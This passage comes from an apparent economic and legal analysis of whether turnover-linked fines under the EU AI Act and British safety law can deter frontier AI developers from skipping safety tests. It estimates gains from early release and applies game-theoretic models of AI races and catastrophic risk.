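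A developer gains less than the revenue it adds, because it pays for computing power to serve each new customer. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m on revenue of $17.0bn. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's losses are widening and that it is still far from profitable.

For a growing company, releasing a model early also does more than add a few weeks of sales. It moves part of the company's later growth forward as well. Write *w* for the number of weeks saved and *a* for the amount by which the run rate grows each week. Let *s* be the share of that growth due to the new model, *m* the share of each extra sale left after the cost of serving the customer, and *T* the number of years for which sales stay higher than they would have been. Then the gain from selling sooner is

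*E* = *w* × *a* × *s* × *m* × *T*

Anthropic's run rate grew by $10bn in October, or about $2.3bn a week, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). Suppose it had saved four weeks by cutting safety work and kept half of each extra sale. If the new model accounted for a tenth of the growth and the effect lasted three months, the gain would be about $110m. If the model accounted for half the growth and the effect lasted a year, the gain would be about $2.3bn. Only the weekly growth comes from published figures. The other inputs are guesses, and reasonable guesses can change the result by a factor of 20.

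Customers do seem to follow the best model, which gives some evidence on *s*. OpenAI's revenue rebounded partly because demand for its newer models picked up, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the same quarter largely to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. But OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, so its models don't explain the whole rebound. Its run rate then stayed flat for two months, which suggests that the boost from a good release may not last long.

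### How long a lead lasts

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how quickly followers catch up by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its developer published the weights. The five flagship models for which he gives figures were between 64 and 175 days behind at launch. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

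Other measurements are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, judged by the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts it at six to seven months on cybersecurity.

The leading developers are much closer to each other. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and Google's Gemini was the closest it had been to them since February (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). A developer that spends four more weeks on tests could easily lose first place to a rival that doesn't.

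A short lead affects the gain in two opposite ways. It makes each week matter more to a company that fears losing its place. Four weeks of testing use up 30% of a 93-day lead, but only 16% of a 177-day lead. But a developer that wins a short lead also has little time to profit from it before a competitor offers much the same thing for less. Mozilla found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discusses the fear that models will become a commodity, which would be disastrous for frontier developers' margins. If that happens, a developer that skips its tests gets a few good months at most and almost no lasting gain.

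The past gap may be a poor guide, though, if AI starts to speed up AI research. The developer with the best model could then improve it faster than its rivals improve theirs, and a lead of three months might grow instead of shrinking. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve AI that improves itself.

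A developer can also lead in research without releasing anything. Raschka points out that developers may have reached his scores earlier with private models. In August Anthropic had a model that appeared more powerful than its best product, and no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A developer that holds back a model for testing loses sales, but if the law allows it, its own researchers can use the model in the meantime. It then loses less by complying than it appears to. If the law requires testing before internal use, the delay also slows its research.

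### What investors pay for a lead

Investors pay for sales they expect in the future. Anthropic's valuation is about 19 times its annual run rate, and OpenAI's is about 25 times. If investors kept to those ratios, a release that added $100m to a developer's annual sales would add $1.9bn to $2.5bn to its value. This estimate is generous, since investors know that some sales are temporary, but it shows why managers might care more about the share price than about this year's revenue.

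Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, is an extreme case. Investors valued it at $32bn in April 2025, when it had no product or revenue, so its entire value depended on what it might build later.

When a developer sells shares, its gain is the increase in price, not the whole sum raised, because the new investors get shares in return. Anthropic sold 956 million shares in November 2026 at $83 each, which brought in about $79bn before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It had planned to charge between $70 and $78 (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026), so the $5 above that range was worth $4.8bn. Nobody knows how much of the higher price was due to any one model, but a developer about to sell shares has a strong reason not to announce a delay in the same month. OpenAI was also raising money that month, reportedly $11bn (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly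 raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

Once a developer lists its shares, it faces pressure every quarter to keep up with competitors. If OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot first, analysts could consider Anthropic slow and too cautious, even if it was right to wait (SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*).

Restraint has not obviously hurt Anthropic's value so far. In April 2026, when investors valued the company at about $380bn, it announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the decision could pay off in the long run. A month later a funding round valued Anthropic at $965bn, and its share sale in November raised the valuation to $1.5tn, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at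 $83 per share*. Investors may have taken the announcement as proof that Anthropic had the best model, which would mean the company could advertise its lead without selling the model. A less famous developer that delayed an ordinary model would not get this benefit.

### What an incident costs apart from fines

If something goes wrong after a developer cuts safety work, customers may leave, victims may sue, legislators may pass stricter laws and staff may resign. These possible losses reduce the gain from the breach, and if they are large enough, the developer will run its tests even without the threat of a fine.

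Customers seem fairly forgiving. Despite the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026, both companies' revenue grew by almost half between July and September. OpenAI's sales then stalled, but nothing in the reports links this to the incidents. However, sales might have grown faster without the incidents, and nobody was seriously hurt in them.

A more serious accident can end a business. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company's chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up on driverless taxis 14 months later, after spending more than $10bn. The fines, mostly for misleading the authorities, came to about $2m. Losing its permits hurt Cruise most, but a regulator in an enforcement-only regime can't threaten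 to take permits away.

A government can sometimes take a product off the market even without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. They were still unavailable later that month. Even so, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the following quarter.

Lawsuits could cost more than fines, as Anthropic's copyright settlement suggests, and they can concern safety testing directly. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before a Google event. In the worst cases, the harm could exceed anything a developer could pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident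 (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Because a developer can lose no more than it owns, fear of a catastrophe deters it less than it should.

The prospect of stricter law is a weak deterrent because the law would apply to every developer. If one developer's accident leads Parliament to require licences, that developer's rivals have to get them too. The careless developer bears only part of the cost, and may benefit if smaller competitors can't afford the paperwork.

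The loss of staff may matter more, because a few hundred people have most of the relevant skills and rivals want to hire them. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m. If skipping the tests drove away even one such person, the developer would probably lose more than the €20m it saved on them. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024, complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. But OpenAI kept growing, and most staff own shares that rise in value with the company.

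Caution can also hurt a developer's business. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for every lawful purpose. According to Nolan, the company warns in its prospectus that the resulting dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and make customers delay or cancel purchases. It also warns that its views on safety could provoke political backlash and disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

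### Adding up the example

Suppose the same developer, with a turnover of €20bn, is on course to double its sales within a year, so its run rate grows by about €385m a week. Suppose also that skipping the tests saved four weeks and that it keeps half of the revenue from each extra sale. The low and high estimates of earlier sales use the same assumptions about *s* and *T* as the calculation for Anthropic. For the lasting lead, suppose investors value the developer at 20 times its sales, or €400bn. The low estimate assumes the lead soon disappears. The high estimate assumes the lead permanently adds 0.5% to the developer's value, on top of the first year's sales.

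| Part of the gain | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests not run | €20m | €20m | Plausible wages and computing costs |
| Sales brought forward | €19m | €385m | Real growth rates, but a guess at the model's effect |
| Lasting lead | €0 | €2bn | Guess |
| **Total** | **€39m** | **€2.4bn** | |

The high estimate is about 60 times the low one, and almost all of the difference comes from the two parts a regulator would find hardest to prove.

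The risk of an incident would reduce both totals. If skipping the tests brings a 4% chance of an incident that costs the developer €1bn, the expected loss is €40m. This would cancel out the low estimate, so a developer that cared only about money would run the tests anyway. The same loss would hardly affect the high estimate.

### Racing for the sake of safety

Developers often describe competition as the obstacle to safety. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and his departure attracted wide coverage in 2026. According to The State of AI, he described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead.

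Anthropic's policies have moved in the same direction. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical account by Tech Trenches, the company replaced this commitment in February 2026 with published goals and grades itself on them. The company still favours some form of slowdown. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will slow down only if the whole industry does, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do.

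The case for fines is stronger in one respect, because part of what a developer gains by skipping its tests is protection against a rival that skips its own. If developers believed that fines would make all of them test, each would have less to fear from taking the time to test, so the gain *g* would fall and a smaller fine would be enough to deter them. They would still be tempted to overtake one another and would still face pressure from any developer that the law could not reach.

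Money may have less effect on a developer that believes it must lead for everyone's sake. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes an essay arguing that Anthropic really does believe that it alone is sufficiently concerned about the dangers of superintelligence, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". Write *b* for the money the company would give up to stay ahead for such reasons. It then complies only when

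*p* × *F* > *g* + *b*

If a developer's managers think a reckless rival might cause a catastrophe by building the technology first, the developer's gain from cutting safety work, *b*, could be larger than any fine a court would impose. Outsiders can't measure *b*, and the managers may not know it either.

But the same beliefs can make *b* negative. Someone who fears that AI could kill millions of people has a reason to run the tests even when skipping them would be profitable. Anthropic also has more freedom than most companies to act on such reasons because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says this duty could lead some investors to discount the shares.

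A developer with a mission still needs money to pursue it, so a fine could hurt by leaving less to spend on computing power. But the fine would have to be very large, since Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131bn on hand even before its share sale. Shareholders at Anthropic who were angry about a fine also could not easily replace the people who had incurred it. A company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses the majority of the board.

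## Comparing the fine with the gain

Converting a turnover-linked fine into days of revenue makes it easier to compare with a gain. A company with steady sales takes in 1% of its annual turnover every 3.65 days. The AI Act's 3% ceiling for providers of general-purpose models therefore equals about 11 days of revenue, the GDPR's upper ceiling of 4% about 15 days, and the AI Act's 7% ceiling for prohibited uses of AI about 26 days.

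Actual fines have equalled much shorter periods of revenue. Meta's record GDPR fine equalled four days of the group's revenue, and LinkedIn's equalled about 12 hours of Microsoft's. Tata Steel took about three hours to earn the amount of its British fine.

### The break-even gain

Write *R* for the company's annual turnover and *k* for the fine as a share of it, so that *F* = *k* × *R*. Under Becker's condition, the company complies when

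*g* < *p* × *k* × *R*

The right-hand side is the break-even gain, the most a company could gain from a breach and still be deterred. At the 3% ceiling and a 30% chance of paying the fine, it is 0.9% of turnover, or 3.3 days of revenue. The table gives the break-even gain for other ceilings and values of *p*, including the low and high estimates for the developer that skipped its tests.

| Chance of paying | 3% ceiling | 4% ceiling | 7% ceiling |
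|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.7 days | 0.9 days | 1.5 days |
| 30% | 3.3 days | 4.4 days | 7.7 days |
| 52% | 5.7 days | 7.6 days | 13.3 days |
| 100% | 11.0 days | 14.6 days | 25.6 days |

These figures are a best case for the regulator because they assume a fine at the ceiling. Suppose the Commission instead set the fine at 20% of the ceiling, the bottom of the data protection board's band for highly serious breaches. With a 3% ceiling and a 30% chance of paying, the break-even gain would be about 16 hours of revenue.

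A developer that releases a model four weeks early gains less than 28 days of revenue, because it would have gone on selling its older models during those weeks and it has to pay for the computing power that each new customer uses. On the earlier assumptions, the developer with a turnover of €20bn gains between €19m and €385m from selling sooner, or between a third of a day and seven days of revenue. The break-even gain of 3.3 days falls inside that range. The lasting lead is a bigger problem for the regulator, because at the high estimate of €2bn it is worth 36 days of revenue, more than the developer would lose if it were certain to pay a 7% fine.

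A developer that skips its tests and misleads the AI Office about them may be fined for each breach. The European Commission's text of Article 101 lists breaching the Act's rules and misleading the Commission as separate grounds for a fine, but does not make clear whether one ceiling covers both. Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, sets its middle ceiling for non-compliance with "any of" a list of provisions, which suggests a separate ceiling for each. If the Commission could impose two full fines, and the developer had a 30% chance of paying each, the break-even gain would double to 6.6 days. It would double even if a single inspection would uncover either both breaches or neither, because expected fines add up. The developer would argue that two maximum fines for one episode were disproportionate, and might well win.

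### Three developers, one breach

Suppose three developers each skip the same tests and release equally dangerous models four weeks early.

The group developer belongs to a technology group with a turnover of €350bn. Its AI sales are €10bn a year and growing by €10bn a year. The independent developer's turnover also grew by €10bn, from €5bn last year to €15bn this year. The start-up has sales of €1m, but investors value it at €30bn.

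The group developer and the independent would each gain about €190m from selling four weeks sooner, assuming that the new model accounts for half of the growth, the effect lasts a year and the developer keeps half of the revenue from each extra sale. The start-up has almost no sales to bring forward, but if a month's lead adds 0.5% to its value, it would gain €150m.

| | Group developer | Independent | Start-up |
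|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover in the preceding year | €350bn | €5bn | €1m |
| Ceiling under Article 101 | €10.5bn | €150m | €15m |
| Gain from releasing four weeks early | €190m | €190m | €150m |
| Expected fine at the ceiling, 6% chance | €630m | €9m | €0.9m |
| Expected fine at the ceiling, 30% chance | €3.2bn | €45m | €4.5m |
| Expected fine at the ceiling, 52% chance | €5.5bn | €78m | €7.8m |

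The group developer would comply if it thought its chance of paying the maximum fine was more than about 2%. If it expected a fine of only a fifth of the maximum, a 9% chance would be enough. Both figures assume that Article 101 counts the whole group's turnover, which is unsettled. If only the €10bn of AI sales counted, the maximum would drop to €300m and the chance of paying it would have to exceed 63%.

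The maximum fine is smaller than the independent company's gain from the breach, so the company would profit even if it were certain to pay. This is partly because the company is growing so fast. The maximum is 11 days of last year's revenue, but sales have since tripled, so it is less than four days of this year's. In general, if a company's sales multiply by *G* in a year, 11 days of last year's revenue equals 11 ÷ *G* days of this year's.

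Slow enforcement can reverse this if the Commission, like the data protection board, uses turnover in the year before the decision. If the independent's turnover reached €45bn by then, the ceiling would be €1.35bn, and a 14% chance of paying that much would outweigh the €190m gain. The chance would have to be 19% if the developer paid three years after the breach and could earn 10% a year in the meantime. But the €190m counts only the earlier sales. If the independent is valued at 20 times its current sales, it is worth €300bn, and a lasting lead that added 0.5% to that value would be worth €1.5bn, more than even the later ceiling.

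The start-up's maximum fine would be €30,000 if it depended on turnover alone. The fixed amount raises the maximum to €15m, which is a tenth of the assumed gain and 0.05% of the company's value. In Britain, the table for micro organisations would give a starting point of £250,000 for the worst breach. The fine would have no ceiling, and the judge should normally add any gain to it, but the prosecution would have to prove a gain that existed only in the price of unlisted shares.

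Cheap duties give a very different result. Suppose the developers must file a document about their model, which costs €200,000 in staff time. No regulator would impose the maximum fine for a missing document, so this example assumes a fine of 1% of the maximum, which is €105m for the group developer, €1.5m for the independent and €150,000 for the start-up. The group developer would file if it saw a 0.2% chance of being fined, and the independent if it saw a 13% chance. The start-up would save money by not filing even if it were certain to be fined, but a fine of 3% of the maximum would deter it at a 44% chance. The regulator also knows who has failed to file, so the chance of a penalty should be high.

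Turnover-linked fines therefore look adequate to make most developers do their paperwork, but inadequate to make any except the group developer wait. The paperwork can still encourage waiting if it must list the tests and their results. A developer that skipped the tests would then have to leave a visible gap or lie, and either would make it more likely to be fined for the larger breach.

### Removing the gain or charging for the harm

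To make a breach unprofitable, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of paying, *g* ÷ *p*. For a gain of €190m and a chance of 30%, that is about €630m. In the economics of law enforcement the usual formula starts from the harm instead. Write *h* for the average harm that the breach causes to others. The fine should be

*F* = *h* ÷ *p*

so that the expected fine, *p* × *F*, equals *h*. A company then bears the cost of what it does to other people, and breaks the rule only if it gains more than they lose.

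The harm-based fine is €3.3bn if skipping the tests causes an average harm of €1bn, but only €167m if the average harm is €50m. In the second case, the developer would release its model early, because it would gain €190m against an expected fine of €50m. Supporters of harm-based fines would accept this outcome, because they do not want fines to stop an activity that is worth more than the damage it does. Limiting fines in this way matters when a rule is badly drafted or courts make mistakes, since a developer that feared ruinous fines might spend months on tests that made nobody safer.

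The argument is weaker for AI safety, because much of a developer's gain may come at its rivals' expense. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which some laboratory wins the commercial prize no matter how fast they all go. Releasing early may win one developer the prize while adding little benefit to society. Unless *h* includes the rivals' losses, a company could pay a harm-based fine and still profit from a release that leaves everyone else worse off.

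A duty to do what is reasonably practicable involves weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk. A court that finds a breach has already decided that the precaution was worth its cost, so there is little reason to let the company pay a fine instead of taking it. A fine that removes the gain from the breach suits such a duty better, with a larger fine for breaches that create greater danger.

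Harm is even harder to estimate than the gain. Suppose that skipping the tests adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills a million people. If a court valued each life at €3m, the pandemic would cost €3tn, and the average harm from skipping the tests would be €300m. If the developer with a turnover of €20bn had a 30% chance of having to pay, the harm-based fine would be €1bn. It could probably afford that, although the AI Act caps its fine at €600m. If it were charged only after a pandemic, the bill would be €3tn.

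### Owing more than the company owns

No developer could pay €3tn. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full penalty or damages, and any amount beyond its assets adds no deterrence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100m might build a nuclear power station that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only the $100m.

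Suppose a company has assets *y* and spends *x* on care, and an accident would cause harm *h* with probability *q*, which falls as *x* rises. The socially best level of care minimizes *x* + *q* × *h*. But a company that must pay for any accident it causes, whether or not it was careful, minimizes *x* + *q* × *y* if its assets are smaller than the harm. Such a company spends less on care the less it owns, and below some level of assets it spends nothing.

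The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose tests costing €20m would cut the chance of a €10bn accident from 2% to 1%. The tests are worthwhile because they prevent €100m of harm on average. A company that is liable whether or not it tests saves an average of 1% of its assets by testing, so it will test only if it has more than €2bn. Under a negligence rule, testing frees the company from liability and saves it an average of 2% of its assets, so it will test if it has more than €1bn.

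The British duty resembles a negligence rule in that a company that has done everything reasonably practicable has committed no offence. But even a rule of this kind does little to deter a developer from risking a rare catastrophe. If the chance of the pandemic without the tests is 1 in 10,000, liability after the event would persuade a developer to spend €20m on the tests only if the developer had more than €200bn to lose.

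A fine for the breach itself largely avoids this problem, because the regulator need not wait for an accident. If the developer has a 30% chance of being fined, the fine must be about €67m to offset a saving of €20m, and about €630m to offset the larger gain of €190m. The independent developer could probably pay either amount, but the law caps the fine at €150m, so the regulator could not impose the larger one.

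If the chance of paying were only 6%, the necessary fine would be about €3.2bn, which some developers could not pay. Even a developer valued at €300bn might not be able to, because its valuation mostly reflects the future sales investors expect, and a single accident can end those expectations, as one did at the driverless-taxi company Cruise. A developer that is running out of money is the hardest to deter, because if it will fail without the new model, a fine due three years later hardly matters to it.

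### The race to the precipice

Becker's condition applies to each developer in isolation, but in a race, a developer's gain from cutting safety work also depends on what its rivals do. The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" *e* measures how much teams mind losing to each other.

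Suppose the teams do not know how capable any of them is, and one of them considers cutting its safety slightly. Its chance of winning rises by 1 ÷ *μ* for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning is worth more than losing by *e* times the safety level. Against that, the team is more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The two effects balance when

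safety level = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which means 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues include no sanctions, but it is easy to add one. Let each team expect a fine of *f* for every unit of safety it leaves out, whether or not it wins. The safety level becomes

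(*μ* ÷ *e*) × (1 ÷ *n* + *f*)

With *μ* and *e* again equal to 1, two teams take full precautions once *f* reaches 0.5, and five teams do so once it reaches 0.8. The expected fine for taking no precautions must therefore be worth half to four-fifths of the prize, rising with the number of competitors. Neither threshold depends on how much the teams sell in the meantime.

### When punishment helps and when it overshoots

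Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study sanctions directly in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Two developers race over many rounds for a large prize. In each round, a developer that plays safe pays a cost and moves one step forward, while one that plays unsafe pays nothing and moves *u* steps (*u* > 1). Both also earn a small income each round in proportion to their speed. If an unsafe developer wins, it loses everything it has earned to a disaster with probability *d*. Many such pairs play, and developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

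The prize is so large that the other payoffs hardly matter. Two safe developers share it. Two unsafe developers also share it and reach it *u* times as fast, but keep it only with probability 1 − *d*. Developers as a group therefore do better by playing safe if *d* is more than 1 − 1/*u*. But a safe developer always loses to an unsafe one. Over one match against each kind of opponent, the safe strategy earns half a prize and the unsafe strategy earns 1.5 × *u* × (1 − *d*) prizes. Safety therefore spreads by imitation only if *d* is more than 1 − 1/(3*u*).

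When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger alone is enough to make developers choose safe development. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off developing safely but end up developing unsafely. Below 33%, they are better off taking the risk.

Han and colleagues then add developers that play safe and punish opponents that play unsafe. A punisher slows the offender down in later rounds, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, and loses some speed itself. Between the two thresholds, this reduces unsafe behaviour, most of all when the punisher loses little speed and the offender loses a lot. If the punishment is strong enough to stop both developers moving forward, safe play can win throughout that range. Below 33%, however, very effective punishment suppresses fast development that would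 have left both better off. Rewarding safe developers does not have this drawback, though it usually works less well than punishment between the thresholds.

In a later version of the model, sanctions apply only to developers that had promised to be safe. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour when risk is in the middle range, without overregulating when risk is low.

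These sanctions slow developers down rather than taking their money. The original version of the model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), comes closer to a fine, because a regulator may catch an unsafe developer in any round. Han and colleagues found that their results still held if a developer that was caught lost everything it had earned in that round. In their main example, the developers share an income of 4 per round, while the prize averages 100 per round. This is discouraging for turnover-linked fines, because turnover corresponds to the income earned during the race, which is much smaller than the prize the developers are racing for.

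Real developers may gain less from winning than the developers in these models. In the models, only the first to finish, or those who tie, get the prize, and the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing work focuses largely on such races. In practice the leading developers are close together, so a company that loses the lead can still sell a good AI model and may regain first place with its next one. In Han and colleagues' model, the disaster also harms only the developer that took the risk, whereas a pandemic would harm its competitors and everyone else.

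More recent models include those who do the punishing. In *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulators have to pay for proper audits, so some may not carry them out. Journalists and other commentators can investigate both the regulators and the developers. *Trust or Check?* (2026) adds users who can check whether an AI system is safe. Developers tend to build safe systems when checking is cheap and the punishment is substantial. If checking is too expensive or the punishment is weak, users may go on adopting unsafe systems.

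Researchers have also asked people to play such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that people also responded to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game for language models, in which an unsafe move covers 1.5 steps and a safe one covers 1, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and each unsafe choice raises the risk of losing everything. A player in a game has far less at stake than a company, but the first study suggests that a developer in second place may be harder to deter than the leader.

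### Why it helps to bind every rival

Suppose two developers each earn €100m if both run their tests. If one skips them, it earns €110m and the other, now behind, earns €70m. If both skip them, they earn €90m each. A developer therefore gains €10m by skipping the tests if its rival runs them, and €20m if its rival skips them too.

If the law binds only one of the two developers, the other will skip its tests. The bound developer then stands to gain €20m by skipping too, so only an expected fine above €20m will stop it. If the law binds both, an expected fine of €15m can be enough, because a developer that expects its rival to test gains only €10m by skipping. But if each expects the other to skip, both still gain €5m after the fine, so a regulator has to make the threat credible to the whole industry at once.

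This saving exists only if a laboratory loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead, as in the example. The experiment with human players fits that assumption, since those who were behind took more risks, but Gan's model does not. With three laboratories, a month's lead raises one laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 35.0%, and a month's delay lowers it to 31.7%. The gain from speeding up is almost the same whatever the rivals do, and so is the fine needed to deter it.

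Even then, a fine on one developer achieves much less than a common rule would. In Gan's model, each of three laboratories decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. When they race, they spend half their computing power on this research, pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If one laboratory alone slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut the share they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%, so one laboratory's restraint achieves 27% of what the common rule does.

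Gan's model has no fines, but its results give a rough idea of how large they would have to be. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. In the race it is about 1.39, equivalent to the 75% chance of catastrophe. A laboratory in the race will accept another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, whereas under the common rule a cut of 0.0025 is enough. Each of the three laboratories counts only a third of the danger it creates, so a fine would have to remove a third of the difference, or about 2.7% of a laboratory's expected value for each month it saved by speeding up. If the laboratory had a 30% chance of paying, the fine would have to be 9% of its value for each month saved. For a developer worth 20 times its turnover, that is about 180% of turnover, or 60 times the AI Act's ceiling.

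The inputs are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the expected fine falls to about 0.5% of the laboratory's value per month, which happens to match the lasting lead assumed for the start-up. The fine itself would still be about 32% of turnover, more than ten times the ceiling.

Theorists disagree about whether the danger itself would hold developers back. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it would not. If a catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, it does not affect a company's choice between leading and following. A penalty on the leader alone makes companies wait until the technology is worth more. To achieve what would be best for both companies, the penalty would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in the catastrophe. Tan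 accepts that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe, and that a leader might treat any smaller penalty as the price of winning.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. Two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the more advanced company gets further ahead of what is safe. If the danger is low, the companies always race. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and the companies can sustain a slower pace without government intervention. In between, both outcomes are possible. The results differ largely because Tan assumes that a rival will soon deploy an equally dangerous system even if one company holds back, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that pauses reduces the risk.

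Fines would be most useful in that middle range, where each company would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. An expected fine well below the gain from winning might be enough to create that trust. But Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, since a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that teams take more risks when they know how capable their rivals are. In their model, however, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can react to a rival that cheats. Real developers release new AI models every few months and can respond to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide. If so, a regulator that wanted fines to work on the whole industry would have reason to tell each developer whether the others had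 run their tests.

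## Checking the comparison against how companies have responded to fines

The AI Act's fines look large enough to make most developers file documents but too small to make many of them wait. That conclusion assumes that a company weighs the expected fine against its gain and acts on the result. No developer has yet paid a fine under the Act, so the best check is how companies have responded to fines in other fields.

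### Fines in Britain after 2016

Fines for health and safety offences rose sharply once a new guideline required judges in England and Wales to set them by turnover band. In 2019 the Sentencing Council compared organisations sentenced for these offences between January and October 2015 with those sentenced between February and November 2016. It left out the months in between because judges may already have been consulting the guideline. The mean fine rose from £40,500 to £221,700, and the median from £12,000 to £60,000.

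The Council also compared HSE's prosecutions over 16 months on either side of the change, 161 cases before and 129 after, and looked up the companies' turnover where it could.

| Size of organisation | Median fine before | Median fine after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro and small | £20,100 | £45,200 | 2.2 times |
| Medium | £20,000 | £100,000 | 5 times |
| Large and very large | £25,000 | £370,800 | 15 times |

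Before 2016 a large company typically paid about a quarter more than a very small one, and afterwards it paid eight times as much. The Council warned that the later offences may have been more serious, and that magistrates had gained the power to impose unlimited fines in March 2015. Neither seems likely to explain a fifteenfold rise. Osborne Clarke's *Steep rise in health and safety fines* counts no fines of £1m or more in 2014, three in 2015 and 19 in 2016.

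The Council measured fines, not accidents, because it wanted to know whether judges were applying the guideline as intended. Its assessment shows that a turnover-based rule can quickly change the fines courts impose, but not that companies became safer.

The expected fine may also have risen much less than the fine itself. *Occupational hazards* (Wilkinson, 2021) gives the number of fines and the average amount for several years. The total in the last column is the product of the two.

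| Year | Fines | Average fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 644 | £54,534 | £35m |
| 2016–17 | 542 | £125,461 | £68m |
| 2018–19 | 368 | £150,326 | £55m |
| 2019–20 | 325 | £110,062 | £36m |

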